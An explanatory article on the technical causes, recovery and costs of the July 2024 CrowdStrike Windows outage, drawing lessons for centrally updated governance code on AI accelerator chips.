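# The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and its lessons for governance code on AI chips

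## Privileged code, remote updates and AI chips

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to its customers' computers, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The program that read the file was privileged code, meaning code with enough power over a machine that its own failure can stop the whole machine. Researchers have proposed putting other privileged code on or beside the chips that train AI models, so that governments or manufacturers could check where the chips are, what work they do and whether their owners have permission to run them. Several of these proposals depend on sending new software or rules to chips already in data centres. If a control can stop AI chips, can an authority update it centrally without stopping them by mistake?

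CrowdStrike's product and the proposed chip controls serve different purposes but have a similar structure. In both, a privileged component that is built to resist being switched off takes instructions from a remote source that sends the same instructions to many machines.

### Layers of authority

Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that a processor running Windows switches between two modes, which give code different powers. Applications such as browsers and spreadsheets run in user mode. Windows gives each one a private region of memory that no other application can alter, so when one crashes, the others keep running. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, where all code shares a single memory space. A mistake in kernel-mode code can damage data belonging to any other part of the system, and a crash there brings down the computer.

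Drivers are programs that connect the operating system to hardware or let outside software observe the system's activity. Many also run in kernel mode, so a driver from an outside company can crash Windows just as Microsoft's own code can. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. A kernel driver can watch the whole system, load before most malware can start, and withstand attempts to disable it, even by an administrator. But kernel code is less resilient because it "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Microsoft recommends keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel and doing the rest, including reading new content, in user mode. It moved its own code for reading font files to user mode.

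Firmware sits below the kernel. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as software written into a device's non-volatile memory, so that it survives a loss of power. It starts and controls the hardware, and one server contains many separate pieces of it. A fault in firmware can disrupt the software above it. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a bug in the firmware of some storage drives at Meta switched those drives to read-only mode and interrupted the training of an AI model. The training software had no error, but it could not write to its disks. Meta's automated tools dealt with the problem by removing the affected servers.

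Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so damage to one layer spreads to those above it and seldom to those below. Deeper damage is also harder to repair, because the usual repair tools are programs that need a working kernel and often a network connection.

### How a remote update reaches a machine

*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) divides code signing among a developer, a signer and a verifier. The developer writes and tests the code, then submits it to the signer. The signer uses a secret number, called a private key, to produce a digital signature, a short string of data that is valid only for that exact code. The verifier is software on the receiving machine that checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make signatures.

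*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document of the internet standards body IETF, describes how devices, mainly small connected ones, receive and install updates. A device either checks a server for updates at intervals or receives a notice that one is available. It reads a manifest, a signed description of the update, and checks that the signer has the authority to sign it. It then downloads the firmware, stores it and restarts. A bootloader, the small program that runs first at start-up, checks the new firmware again before handing over control. Device makers generally avoid updating at least a minimal part of the bootloader, because a failed update there could leave the device unable to start.

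AI chips already work in a similar way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips contain a security processor that starts from read-only memory. It verifies the signature on a second piece of firmware, which verifies and loads a third that manages the chip. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* adds that the company ships the management firmware with its ordinary driver, so an operator who installs a new driver also gets new firmware.

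These checks establish who sent the update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it works. Moran lists nine decisions that a device must make before applying new firmware, including whether to trust the author, whether the file is corrupt, whether it suits the device and whether it is older than the current version. Refusing older versions, called downgrade protection, causes difficulties when the newer version is faulty. None of the nine decisions concerns whether the firmware will run properly. A device could hardly judge that before running the code, so the responsibility lies with whoever tested and approved the update before it was signed.

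The NIST white paper *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018) recommends that organisations review code before signing it and consider requiring two people to approve it. For AI chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a chip should accept an update only if it has valid signatures from a minimum number of designated parties, which could be states. This protects against one party imposing rules on the others. It offers much less protection against a bug that all of them overlook, because once they have signed the faulty update, every chip will accept it.

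### Code updates and policy updates

A code update replaces the instructions installed on a machine, while a policy update changes only the rules or data those instructions read. Vendors value policy updates for their speed. CrowdStrike's product needs frequent new descriptions of attackers' behaviour, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". That description is accurate, and it explains why Microsoft's certification tests don't cover every file the product uses. CrowdStrike submits each new version of its Windows program for testing with the data files current on that date, so the tests don't include files it issues later.

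Nvidia's chips have a similar division. The Linux kernel documentation describes settings called "knobs", which an operator can change without a firmware update and which control features such as memory error correction and the links between chips. Each knob has an active value for the current session and a stored value that the chip applies at later start-ups, so a restart would not fix a bad stored value.

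New data can trigger an old bug. Suppose a chip carries a small program that lets it work only in approved regions, and the programmers reserved memory for eight region codes. For a year, no policy lists more than five, so nobody notices that the program fails to check the length of the list. Then the authority approves four more regions and sends out a policy that lists nine. The program stores eight codes in the reserved space and writes the ninth over the neighbouring memory, which holds the address of the next instruction. The program then jumps to a meaningless address and halts. Every chip runs the same program and receives the same file, so they all halt.

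The signature on that file was genuine, and each of its nine codes named a real region. The program had passed its tests because they used short lists, and the file had passed because its tests compared it with the written rules for policies, which set no maximum length. Only running this file on this program would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's update failed in the same general way, because the July file was the first to use a data field that the installed program had never handled correctly.

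Petrie and Aarne suggest different voting rules for code and data. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority of the parties, while a change to a parameter file, within a specified range of values, might need fewer votes. This is a reasonable way to share power, since a parameter gives less scope for abuse. Its safety depends on whether somebody has tested the program across all the permitted values. If so, the limit protects the system, and a maximum of eight regions would have stopped the file in the example. If not, the lighter procedure lets through the kind of change that crashed Windows.

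### Accelerators and the code that would govern them

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips working together. In each step, groups of chips process different portions of the training data and calculate gradients, which are numerical corrections to the model. The groups then exchange their gradients, add them up and apply the total before beginning the next step. In Meta's largest runs, an ordinary step lasts about 20 seconds.

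Most large systems require every GPU to be working at once. When one fails, the whole job goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Salpekar and colleagues found this tolerable with about 32,000 GPUs, where the job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes, with up to 10 minutes to recover from each. That leaves as little as 8 minutes of work in every 18, or 44%. To reduce the loss, they divide the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs. A failure then takes one replica offline while the others continue, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%.

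That remedy suits failures that happen one at a time. Salpekar and colleagues do not discuss governance updates, but a rough calculation suggests that an update working on 99.9% of chips could still stop an entire job. If a job ran on 100,000 chips in 20 replicas of 5,000, and an update halted one chip in a thousand at random, about 100 chips would stop, roughly five in each replica. The chance that any given replica would lose no chips is below 1%, and the chance that all 20 would lose at least one is roughly 87%.

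Governance code is privileged code on or beside an AI chip that reports on, verifies or restricts how the chip is used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, though some, such as billing records and on-site inspections, need no code on the chip. Location reporting is one of the simpler mechanisms that do need it. Servers at known places send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

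A second mechanism is the operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, a chip will not run some or all work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update might add such licences to existing chips. A licence could cover a fixed amount of computation or a fixed period, and the issuer could require a report of the chip's location or activity before renewing it.

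Limits on the workload itself require the chip, or something next to it, to measure what is running and block a training run that exceeds some threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a proposal known as flexHEG, assigns this task to a guarantee processor, an auxiliary processor that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor the data going in and out. It could also produce attestation, cryptographic evidence of a device's identity and of the code it runs. In April 2026 Ansari judged that on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still needed research and development, so evidence about how centrally updated controls fail has to come mostly from other industries.

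### When the control itself breaks

Engineers call a control fail-closed if the system it guards stops when the control breaks, and fail-open if the system keeps running. For example, a bank vault that stays locked in a power cut is fail-closed, while a fire exit that unlocks is fail-open.

Code that only reports can be allowed to fail open. If it breaks, training continues and leaves a gap in the evidence that an inspector can ask about. Petrie and Aarne observe that voluntary updates are enough for such code, because the attestation shows which version of the rules a chip was following. Enforcement is harder because, if a chip keeps working when its control breaks, an operator who dislikes a rule has a reason to break the control or ignore the update that contains the rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues therefore suggest that the guarantee processor should block any chip that has not installed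 a firmware update within a set interval, such as three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise describes updates with a limited lifetime, after which the device locks down unless a new one is in place.

A deadline of this kind closes the loophole but creates a hazard. An authority that finds a fault halfway through a release would normally pause the release and investigate. But during the pause, every chip still waiting for its update gets closer to its deadline, and if the pause lasts long enough, all of those chips stop. A longer deadline would allow more time to investigate, but as Petrie and Aarne point out, it would also let an operator ignore a new rule for correspondingly longer.

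Choosing whether a chip should fail open or closed also does not determine what happens if the control itself crashes. Windows stopped because CrowdStrike's code crashed inside the kernel when it read a bad file, not because anyone had decided that it should. One of Petrie and Aarne's designs routes all data to and from the accelerator through the guarantee processor. If that processor froze, the data would presumably stop too, whatever its rules required in a failure. To fail open in practice, the chip would need a route around the control that still worked when the control did not, and an operator trying to evade the rules would look for that route.

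## How the CrowdStrike update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Customers install a program called the sensor on each laptop or server, and on Windows the sensor includes a kernel driver named csagent.sys. Windows notifies the driver of events such as the creation of a file, and the driver compares them with patterns of behaviour that CrowdStrike associates with attackers. CrowdStrike sends those patterns separately from the driver, and on 19 July 2024 it sent one that relied on information the driver's code had never supplied.

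### Two routes to the same machine

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. Sensor Content is the code, including machine-learning models, that comes with each new version of the sensor. CrowdStrike runs a new version on its own computers first, then releases it to early adopters and later to everyone. Customers can install the latest version or stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content is the data that CrowdStrike sends out between versions, and in July 2024 it went through none of these stages.

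Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said under oath in September 2024 that the company issued 10 to 12 content updates a day and sent each to all customers "in one session" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). An airline that kept its most important servers two versions behind on CrowdStrike's software would still have received each content update along with everyone else.

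A Template Type is a blank form built into the sensor's code, with a fixed set of fields, each for one fact about an event. Engineers fill in the form on CrowdStrike's servers, entering a pattern for each field, to create a Template Instance. A pattern may be specific, such as a name beginning with certain letters, or a wildcard, which accepts anything. A program on the servers called the Content Validator checks each instance against a file that defines the fields of every Template Type. CrowdStrike then bundles the approved instances into a numbered Channel File and sends it to the sensors, which save it to disk. On the customer's machine, a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads the patterns and tests events against them.

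Channel File 291 holds patterns for named pipes, which are connections that Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Most named pipes are harmless, but attackers also use them to control software they have planted on a machine. CrowdStrike added a Template Type for detecting this in sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024. The file's name ends in ".sys", like a Windows driver's, but it contains only data.

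### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The definitions file listed 21 fields for the new Template Type, but the code that gathered the facts about each pipe supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the definitions file also determined what engineers saw when they filled in a form, and the Content Validator relied on the same file. The form and the validator therefore both treated the twenty-first field as valid. Finding the mistake required comparing the definitions file with the sensor's code, which CrowdStrike's process for building the sensor did not do.

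For almost five months the mismatch had no effect, because every instance had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter never looked the value up. On 19 July CrowdStrike issued two more instances, aimed at pipes it had recently seen in attacks. One had a specific pattern in field 21, so the next time Windows notified the driver of pipe activity, the interpreter tried to fetch a twenty-first value from a list of 20.

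CrowdStrike's shorter, simpler accounts wrongly place the fault in the July update. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, and Meyers's written testimony to the House refers to "an extra input" in the July data. But the July file matched its written specification, so an engineer who checked it line by line against that specification would have found nothing wrong. The error was in software that CrowdStrike had shipped in February.

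### How a missing value stopped the computer

A smaller program can fail in the same way. Suppose a form has three fields: the name of the pipe, the program that created it and the user's account. The sensor's code supplies only the first two. It stores them in a memory of six cells, as follows.

| Cell | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | The record for the pipe's name starts at cell 3 |
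| 2 | 5 | The record for the program's name starts at cell 5 |
| 3 | 14 | Length of the pipe's name |
| 4 | update_channel | The pipe's name |
| 5 | 9 | Length of the program's name |
| 6 | notes.exe | The program's name |

To find the pipe's name, the interpreter reads the number 3 in cell 1 and goes to cell 3, where the record begins. An instance with a pattern for the pipe's name and wildcards elsewhere works every time. Then an engineer writes an instance with a pattern for the user's account. The interpreter tries to read a third location from cell 3, but that cell holds the number 14, the length of the pipe's name. The interpreter treats 14 as a location and the program fails because there is no cell 14 to read.

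Something very similar seems to have happened on the real machines. CrowdStrike published part of a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory from the moment it failed. It shows a row of 20 eight-byte addresses, each pointing to a record of the length and location of a piece of text. The interpreter read the value 160 bytes from the start of the row, where a twenty-first address would have been. CrowdStrike notes only that this value did not point to valid memory, but the addresses in the dump show that the record for the first input began at exactly that position. So the interpreter apparently read the length of the first piece of text, 106, along with some leftover bytes, as an address. Microsoft analysed a dump from another machine that crashed at the same instruction, with 116 in the equivalent place.

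The code had one safeguard, which was to check that an address was not zero before using it. Programmers usually use zero to mark a missing value. The number that the interpreter had picked up was not zero, so it passed the check. A bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list, would have caught the error, but the interpreter had none for these inputs.

Meyers told the House subcommittee that the sensor had tried to "move a chess piece to someplace where there's no square", according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers question CrowdStrike exec over July IT outage* (2024). The comparison is accurate if one adds that CrowdStrike's own specification listed the missing input that the sensor tried to read.

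CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from errors in its data. But the interpreter ran in the kernel, and according to the diagnostic text in the crash dump, normal error handling cannot catch a reference to invalid system memory. Windows therefore halted the whole machine and displayed its blue error screen. Restarting often did not fix the problem, because the faulty file was already on the disk and the driver loads early in start-up.

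### Whether attackers could have used the bug

Attackers can sometimes use a memory error in the kernel to take over a computer. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, argued that the CrowdStrike bug could be exploited this way. As SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Dismisses Claims of Exploitability in Falcon Sensor Bug* reported, Qihoo described the engine that processes CrowdStrike's patterns as Turing-complete, meaning it could in principle carry out any computation. Qihoo concluded that an attacker with the right technique could gain control of kernel memory and run code there. It cited as a precedent the Duqu virus, which exploited an engine of this type in Windows' font software.

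CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), published on 7 August, rejected the claim. The company had traced the misread value through the rest of the code and found that the sensor used it only as text to compare with a pattern. The sensor did not use the value to write to memory or to choose the next instruction. According to CrowdStrike, even an attacker with complete control of the value could not have run code. CrowdStrike also disputed Qihoo's description of the engine, saying that it performs a fixed sequence of text comparisons and cannot reserve memory or change its own instructions.

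CrowdStrike knows the code better than Qihoo and says that outside reviewers agreed with it, though it had an obvious interest in the answer. Qihoo's argument, as SecurityWeek quotes it, rests on the general design of the engine and includes no working attack. An editor at SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, thought the dispute would depend on whether anyone could publicly demonstrate the technique on an unpatched sensor. Without such a demonstration, CrowdStrike's case is stronger because it deals with what happened to this particular value. The University of Michigan's *CrowdStrike Falcon zero-day privilege escalation* describes a flaw that does let local users gain extra privileges, but it is a separate problem in the feature that removes malicious macros from Office documents.

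The same analysis describes how CrowdStrike protects Channel Files from tampering. The sensor accepts them only from a server with a particular certificate. It checks each file against a cryptographic fingerprint on arrival and again before loading it from disk, and stores it in a folder that only administrators can change. Like firmware signatures, these measures guard against outsiders, so they did not stop the harmful file of 19 July, which came from CrowdStrike itself.

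### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the new version of Channel File 291 at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27 UTC, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Microsoft dates the release to 18 July, presumably because it was still the evening of the 18th at its headquarters near Seattle. When a member of Congress asked whether AI had decided to launch the update, Meyers said it had not and that the release followed standard procedure.

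Machines were at risk if they ran Windows with version 7.11 or later of the sensor and downloaded the file during those 78 minutes. A laptop that stayed switched off until 05:27 was safe, as was a machine with an older sensor, which had no Template Type for named pipes. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but could not restart those that had already crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Spread evenly over the 78 minutes, that would be about 109,000 machines a minute. At that rate, a team that needed ten minutes to recognise the problem and stop the release would have lost more than a million machines.

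Microsoft did not revise its estimate of 8.5 million affected machines, though some later reports called it far too low. Microsoft had written that the machines that sent it crash reports were a subset of those affected, because it collects only a sample of reports, and only from customers who agree to share them. Slashdot's *Global Computer Outage Impact Vastly Underestimated, Microsoft Admits* incorrectly stated that, according to Microsoft, 8.5 million was only a "subset" of the machines affected.

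The small percentage understates the damage, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations. Meyers's testimony lists 298 of the 500 largest US companies and 43 of the 50 states among CrowdStrike's customers. If an organisation had the sensor on all its Windows machines, most of its computers could crash, depending on how many were online that night.

### Why Macs and Linux machines escaped

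Computers running macOS and Linux kept working because they do not use Channel File 291, so CrowdStrike never sent them the faulty pattern. macOS and Linux would probably have differed in how well they coped with a similar fault of their own.

Apple has spent several years moving third-party security tools out of the macOS kernel. Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage*, a newsletter article for software engineers, points out that a crash in CrowdStrike's program would not bring down a whole Mac. On Linux, security tools usually run in the kernel, as they do on Windows. The article quotes an engineer at a civic technology organisation who said that a CrowdStrike update crashed all of the organisation's Linux servers in April 2024, three months before the Windows outage, and that they would not restart until staff removed CrowdStrike's software. According to the engineer, CrowdStrike later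 explained that its tests had not covered the version of Linux on those servers, even though the company officially supported it.

This is one person's account from an online forum. If it is accurate, Linux machines avoided the July crash because the faulty file was meant for Windows, and they had no special protection against a bad file meant for Linux. CrowdStrike would also have had recent evidence that its updates could stop a customer's servers all at once.

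### Why earlier successes were weak evidence

According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company trusted the July update because the Template Type had passed its tests in March, the Content Validator had approved the new instances, and earlier instances had worked on customers' machines. All three reasons were true, but none involved a specific pattern in field 21.

During development, CrowdStrike ran the same 12 automated test cases on every supported version of Windows and repeated them with each new build. The hand-picked test data always had a wildcard in field 21, so the tests never tried any other value in that critical field. They were mainly meant to confirm that information flowed through the Template Type correctly and produced the right alerts. One of the SANS editors thought the developers had worked harder to show that the feature worked than to show that it could do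 no harm, a common cause of software errors.

The stress test on 5 March checked whether the Template Type would slow a machine down or produce too many detections. CrowdStrike runs such tests with an instance that matches any possible value, so that it responds to as many events as possible. Such an instance is in effect made of wildcards, so it puts a heavy load on the computer without making the comparison that would have crashed it.

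CrowdStrike released the first instance to customers later that day and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four worked, but this was weak evidence that later instances would work too. Even if half of all possible instances were faulty, four chosen at random would all work about one time in 16. These four were also not a fair sample, because they all had a wildcard in field 21. Running each one on a very large number of machines for months added little evidence. It could reveal a fault that appears only on unusual hardware, but when every machine runs the same code on the same data, a logic fault appears on nearly all of them or none.

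CrowdStrike had used the same validation and testing processes for a decade without such an incident, according to Meyers. It was issuing 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year. If one update in 10,000 could crash Windows, CrowdStrike would expect a crash about once every two and a half years, so a year or two without one would be weak evidence that the updates were safe. Even a rate that low is serious for a company that sends every update to every customer at once.

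Microsoft's certification had a similar gap. Before Microsoft certifies a driver, its maker must run checks that include feeding the driver malformed input, analysing its code for mistakes and monitoring it as it runs. CrowdStrike put each new version of the sensor through this process with the Channel Files in use at the time. But it released version 7.11 on 28 February and the first instance for named pipes on 5 March, so there were presumably no live patterns for named pipes to include when it certified that version. Versions it certified in the following months would have read Channel File 291, but only with a wildcard in field 21.

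Certification showed that the driver ran properly with the data in use at the time. Similarly, a government that certified an AI chip's governance code together with the current policy would learn little more than that the code ran properly with that policy. The result would apply to the next policy only if that policy used the same features of the code.

### CrowdStrike's six findings

The root cause analysis lists six findings and a remedy for each. The findings relate to the crash in different ways, although CrowdStrike presents them together as a "confluence" of problems. The last column below gives each finding's relation to the crash, inferred from CrowdStrike's description of the remedy.

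| Finding | Remedy | Probable effect on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| The build process did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code | CrowdStrike added the comparison on 27 July | No crash: engineers would have found the mismatch before releasing version 7.11 |
| The interpreter had no bounds check on its list of values | CrowdStrike wrote one on 25 July and planned to deliver it to existing sensors by 9 August | No crash: the interpreter would have refused to read a twenty-first value |
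| Tests of the Template Type covered too few kinds of pattern | New tests put a specific pattern in every field | No crash for customers: a test machine would have failed during development |
| The Content Validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values | The validator now allows only wildcards in field 21, with a more general check due by 19 August | No crash: the validator would have rejected the instance |
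| CrowdStrike did not run each new instance in the interpreter before release | New procedures require a test of every instance | No crash for customers: a test machine would have failed before release |
| CrowdStrike did not release instances in stages | It introduced staged deployment and gave customers more control over timing | A crash on fewer machines |

Any one of the first five remedies would have been enough to prevent the crash. The bounds check was arguably the most important, because it runs on the customer's machine at the moment of the error. It would have worked despite the wrong number in the code, the gaps in the tests and the false assumption in the validator. The machine would have kept running, though probably without the new pattern. That is a small loss for a security product, but an AI chip that skipped a rule it couldn't read would be failing open.

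A bounds check catches only one kind of mistake. Running the finished file on a real sensor would reveal many others, provided that they cause failures quickly. In its lawsuit against CrowdStrike, Delta Air Lines alleged that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue much of its case, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the allegation was true. According to CrowdStrike's own account, the crash came at the next notification about a named pipe. Windows programs routinely use named pipes, so a single Windows computer with version 7.11 of the sensor would very probably have crashed soon after it received the file.

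The equivalent test for AI chips would take more work, but it would still cost far less than a stopped data centre. An authority would need an example of every chip model and firmware version in service, because a policy that runs safely on the newest firmware might crash an older version. It would also need to make each test chip do the kind of work that triggers the new rule, since an idle chip might never evaluate it.

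Staged deployment would have limited the crash, whereas the other remedies would have prevented it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 machines first, most of those would have failed, but it could have stopped the release there. Staged deployment also doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what kind of mistake to look for, as the people who wrote the 12 test cases and the validator had to do. The idea was not new in 2024. Representative Eric Swalwell told the House hearing that Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007. Afterwards it began to release updates incrementally, moved code out of the kernel and built a way to return a machine automatically to a working state. CrowdStrike already released its sensor code in stages but, as Meyers explained, had not done the same for content because it did not treat content as code.

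## Recovery and losses after the CrowdStrike crash

When CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, machines that had already crashed still had it on their disks. Each had to start up, connect to the internet and download the corrected version before crashing again. Many couldn't, so people had to repair them one at a time.

### A race at start-up

CrowdStrike fixed the fault by releasing a new version of Channel File 291. It did not need to delete the old version because, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024), the sensor ignores the faulty file once the folder contains a newer one. Machines that were still running received the new file automatically.

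A crashed machine had less time to download the corrected file. Because the driver loads early in start-up, it read the faulty file again, and the machine would crash at the next notification about a named pipe. Meanwhile, Windows was still setting up the network connection that the sensor needed for the download. If the download finished before that notification, the machine recovered. Otherwise it crashed, restarted and tried again, a cycle known as a boot loop.

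CrowdStrike therefore first advised restarting the machine, preferably on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. Cyber Florida reported that some virtual machines needed as many as 15 restarts. A machine with a one-in-five chance of finishing the download on each restart would succeed within 15 attempts about 96% of the time. But a laptop that always crashed before its Wi-Fi connected would never recover this way.

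On 23 July CrowdStrike tried another remote remedy by adding the faulty file to a list of known-bad files on its servers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that this could free some machines from the loop if they had a strong network connection. Like the new file, it could only help a machine that reached CrowdStrike's servers before crashing. An AI chip could be cut off from repair in the same way if a bad policy halted the processor that downloads policies, because the chip could not then receive a correct policy from the authority.

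### Repair by hand

Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* gives the manual repair in 12 steps. The user forces the computer off and restarts it in safe mode, which loads Windows without most third-party drivers. They then open a command window, find the files in CrowdStrike's folder whose names begin with "C-00000291", delete them and restart normally. CrowdStrike's sensor loads without the faulty file and downloads the corrected one.

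A technician could do this quickly on one machine, but disk encryption often added a step. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, may require a recovery key before the computer can start in safe mode. Microsoft instructs users to look up the key on a phone, since the computer is unusable. CrowdStrike published guides for retrieving keys from at least six management systems. An organisation that kept its keys on its own Windows server might have had to repair that server first.

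Microsoft soon released a program that carried out most of the repair steps from a USB drive (*New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices*, 2024), but somebody still had to plug the drive into each computer. CrowdStrike made a video showing remote employees how to do the repair themselves.

Virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers in a data centre, have no USB socket. An administrator had to detach the crashed machine's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the file there and return the disk. Ghai (2024), in *Recovery options for Azure Virtual Machines (VM) affected by CrowdStrike Falcon agent*, reduced this to three commands for customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. One customer replied that the last command failed on machines moved from their company's own data centre. Customers could also restore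 a backup made before 04:09, or ask Microsoft to change how a machine started so that it could download the corrected file.

These methods were awkward for a single machine, but a script could repeat them across many. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) concluded that businesses relying on physical computers recovered more slowly than those in the cloud, and scripting may be the reason. Microsoft later developed Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a physical computer fetch a repair over the network when it cannot start.

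### How one hospital group recovered

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the recovery at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The first reports of crashes reached its IT staff at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file. The executive on call learned of the crashes at 3:40, and by 4:45 the staff knew CrowdStrike's update was the cause. At 8:20 employees received an email with instructions to restart crashed computers twice.

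ECU Health counted 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. A restart fixed most of them, but 729, or about 8%, needed hands-on repair. If each repair took 20 minutes, that work would have taken about 240 hours, while repairing all 8,647 by hand would have taken nearly 2,900. The group recovered most devices within a day.

Its servers were easier to recover if they didn't keep changes between restarts. About 700 of them delivered the electronic health record and other applications to staff. At each restart, these servers load a clean copy of their software and discard any changes made since the last one. About a third crashed, and restarting fixed them once CrowdStrike had corrected the file. Servers that kept their changes, such as those that handled printing, needed the manual repair. An AI data centre could also restore its servers from clean copies, but a faulty policy stored in a chip's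 own memory would remain unless the chip discarded it too.

The health record itself stayed available throughout, partly because the update arrived at night, when few of the servers were in use. The group had also issued mobile phones to many clinical staff in the preceding months, so they could record medication even where nearby workstations had failed.

### What the recovery figures measured

CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online on 24 July, nearly six days after the crash, and about 99% on 29 July. It calculated these percentages by comparing the number of sensors connecting to its servers with the number before the update, on what it called a week-over-week basis. It published no figure for the first five days, when the disruption was greatest.

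The percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. CrowdStrike's updates did not give the total number of sensors, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the crashed machines had recovered. Suppose customers had 20 million Windows sensors and 8.5 million of the machines crashed. Even if they had all crashed at once, 57.5% of the sensors would have stayed online. When 97% of sensors were online, 600,000 machines would still have been offline, or 7% of those that crashed. If there were 40 million sensors, 1.2 million machines would still have been offline at 97%, or 14% of those that crashed.

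The later figure, 99%, is even harder to interpret because CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. It is consistent with a full recovery, but also with many thousands of machines still being out of action. Adam Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that about 99% of sensors were "back on-line", which a listener could easily take to mean 99% of the machines that had crashed.

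A connected sensor also shows only that the computer is running, not that its business applications work. An authority that measured recovery from a bad policy by counting the AI chips that reported in would have the same two problems. It would need to track the chips that had received the policy separately and check that they were doing useful work again.

### Disruption at hospitals

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues measured the outage's effect on American hospitals without relying on CrowdStrike's data. They were already scanning hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks, so they had records from the two weeks before the outage and the two weeks after it. All 2,232 hospitals in the study used health-record software from the company Epic.

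The researchers looked for disruption in two ways. Every three hours, they counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded to a probe, and they flagged a hospital if the count was at least two standard deviations from its two-week average. About every two and a half hours, they also contacted the servers through which hospitals share health records with other software. They found disruption at 759 hospitals, or 34%. Of these, 460 showed up only in the address counts, 206 only in the server checks, and 93 in both.

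The evidence from the record servers is clearer because the study compares the outage with ordinary days. Failures averaged 6 a day before the outage, rose to 128 on 19 July and averaged 10.5 a day afterwards. The main results include no such comparison for the address counts, which can also differ from their average by chance, so some of those 460 hospitals may have had unrelated faults.

Four researchers then tried to identify what 1,098 disrupted services did. They classified 239, or 22%, as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, medical imaging and portals where staff read health records. More than half were irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most disruption was short: 58% of the hospitals flagged by address counts seem to have recovered within six hours, while 8% took more than 48. (The study calls these "services", but the percentages fit the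 number of hospitals.)

Tully and colleagues did not confirm the disruptions with the hospitals or measure any effect on patients' health. They inferred the cause from the timing, and their method works poorly on services in the cloud or behind firewalls. It also cannot detect a crashed workstation on a ward. At ECU Health, about 60% of devices crashed while the health record system stayed up, so a similar hospital might have looked normal from outside. Tully and colleagues also write that every affected computer needed direct manual access, which overstates the difficulty of recovery, since restarts fixed most of ECU Health's.

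### Estimates of the financial loss

The most widely quoted estimate of the loss is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. The estimate covers only direct losses to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, and leaves out losses that spread to customers and suppliers. Parametrix combined its monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses with a model of what interruptions cost, but did not publish the formula. It released the figure on 24 July, before companies had reported their own losses.

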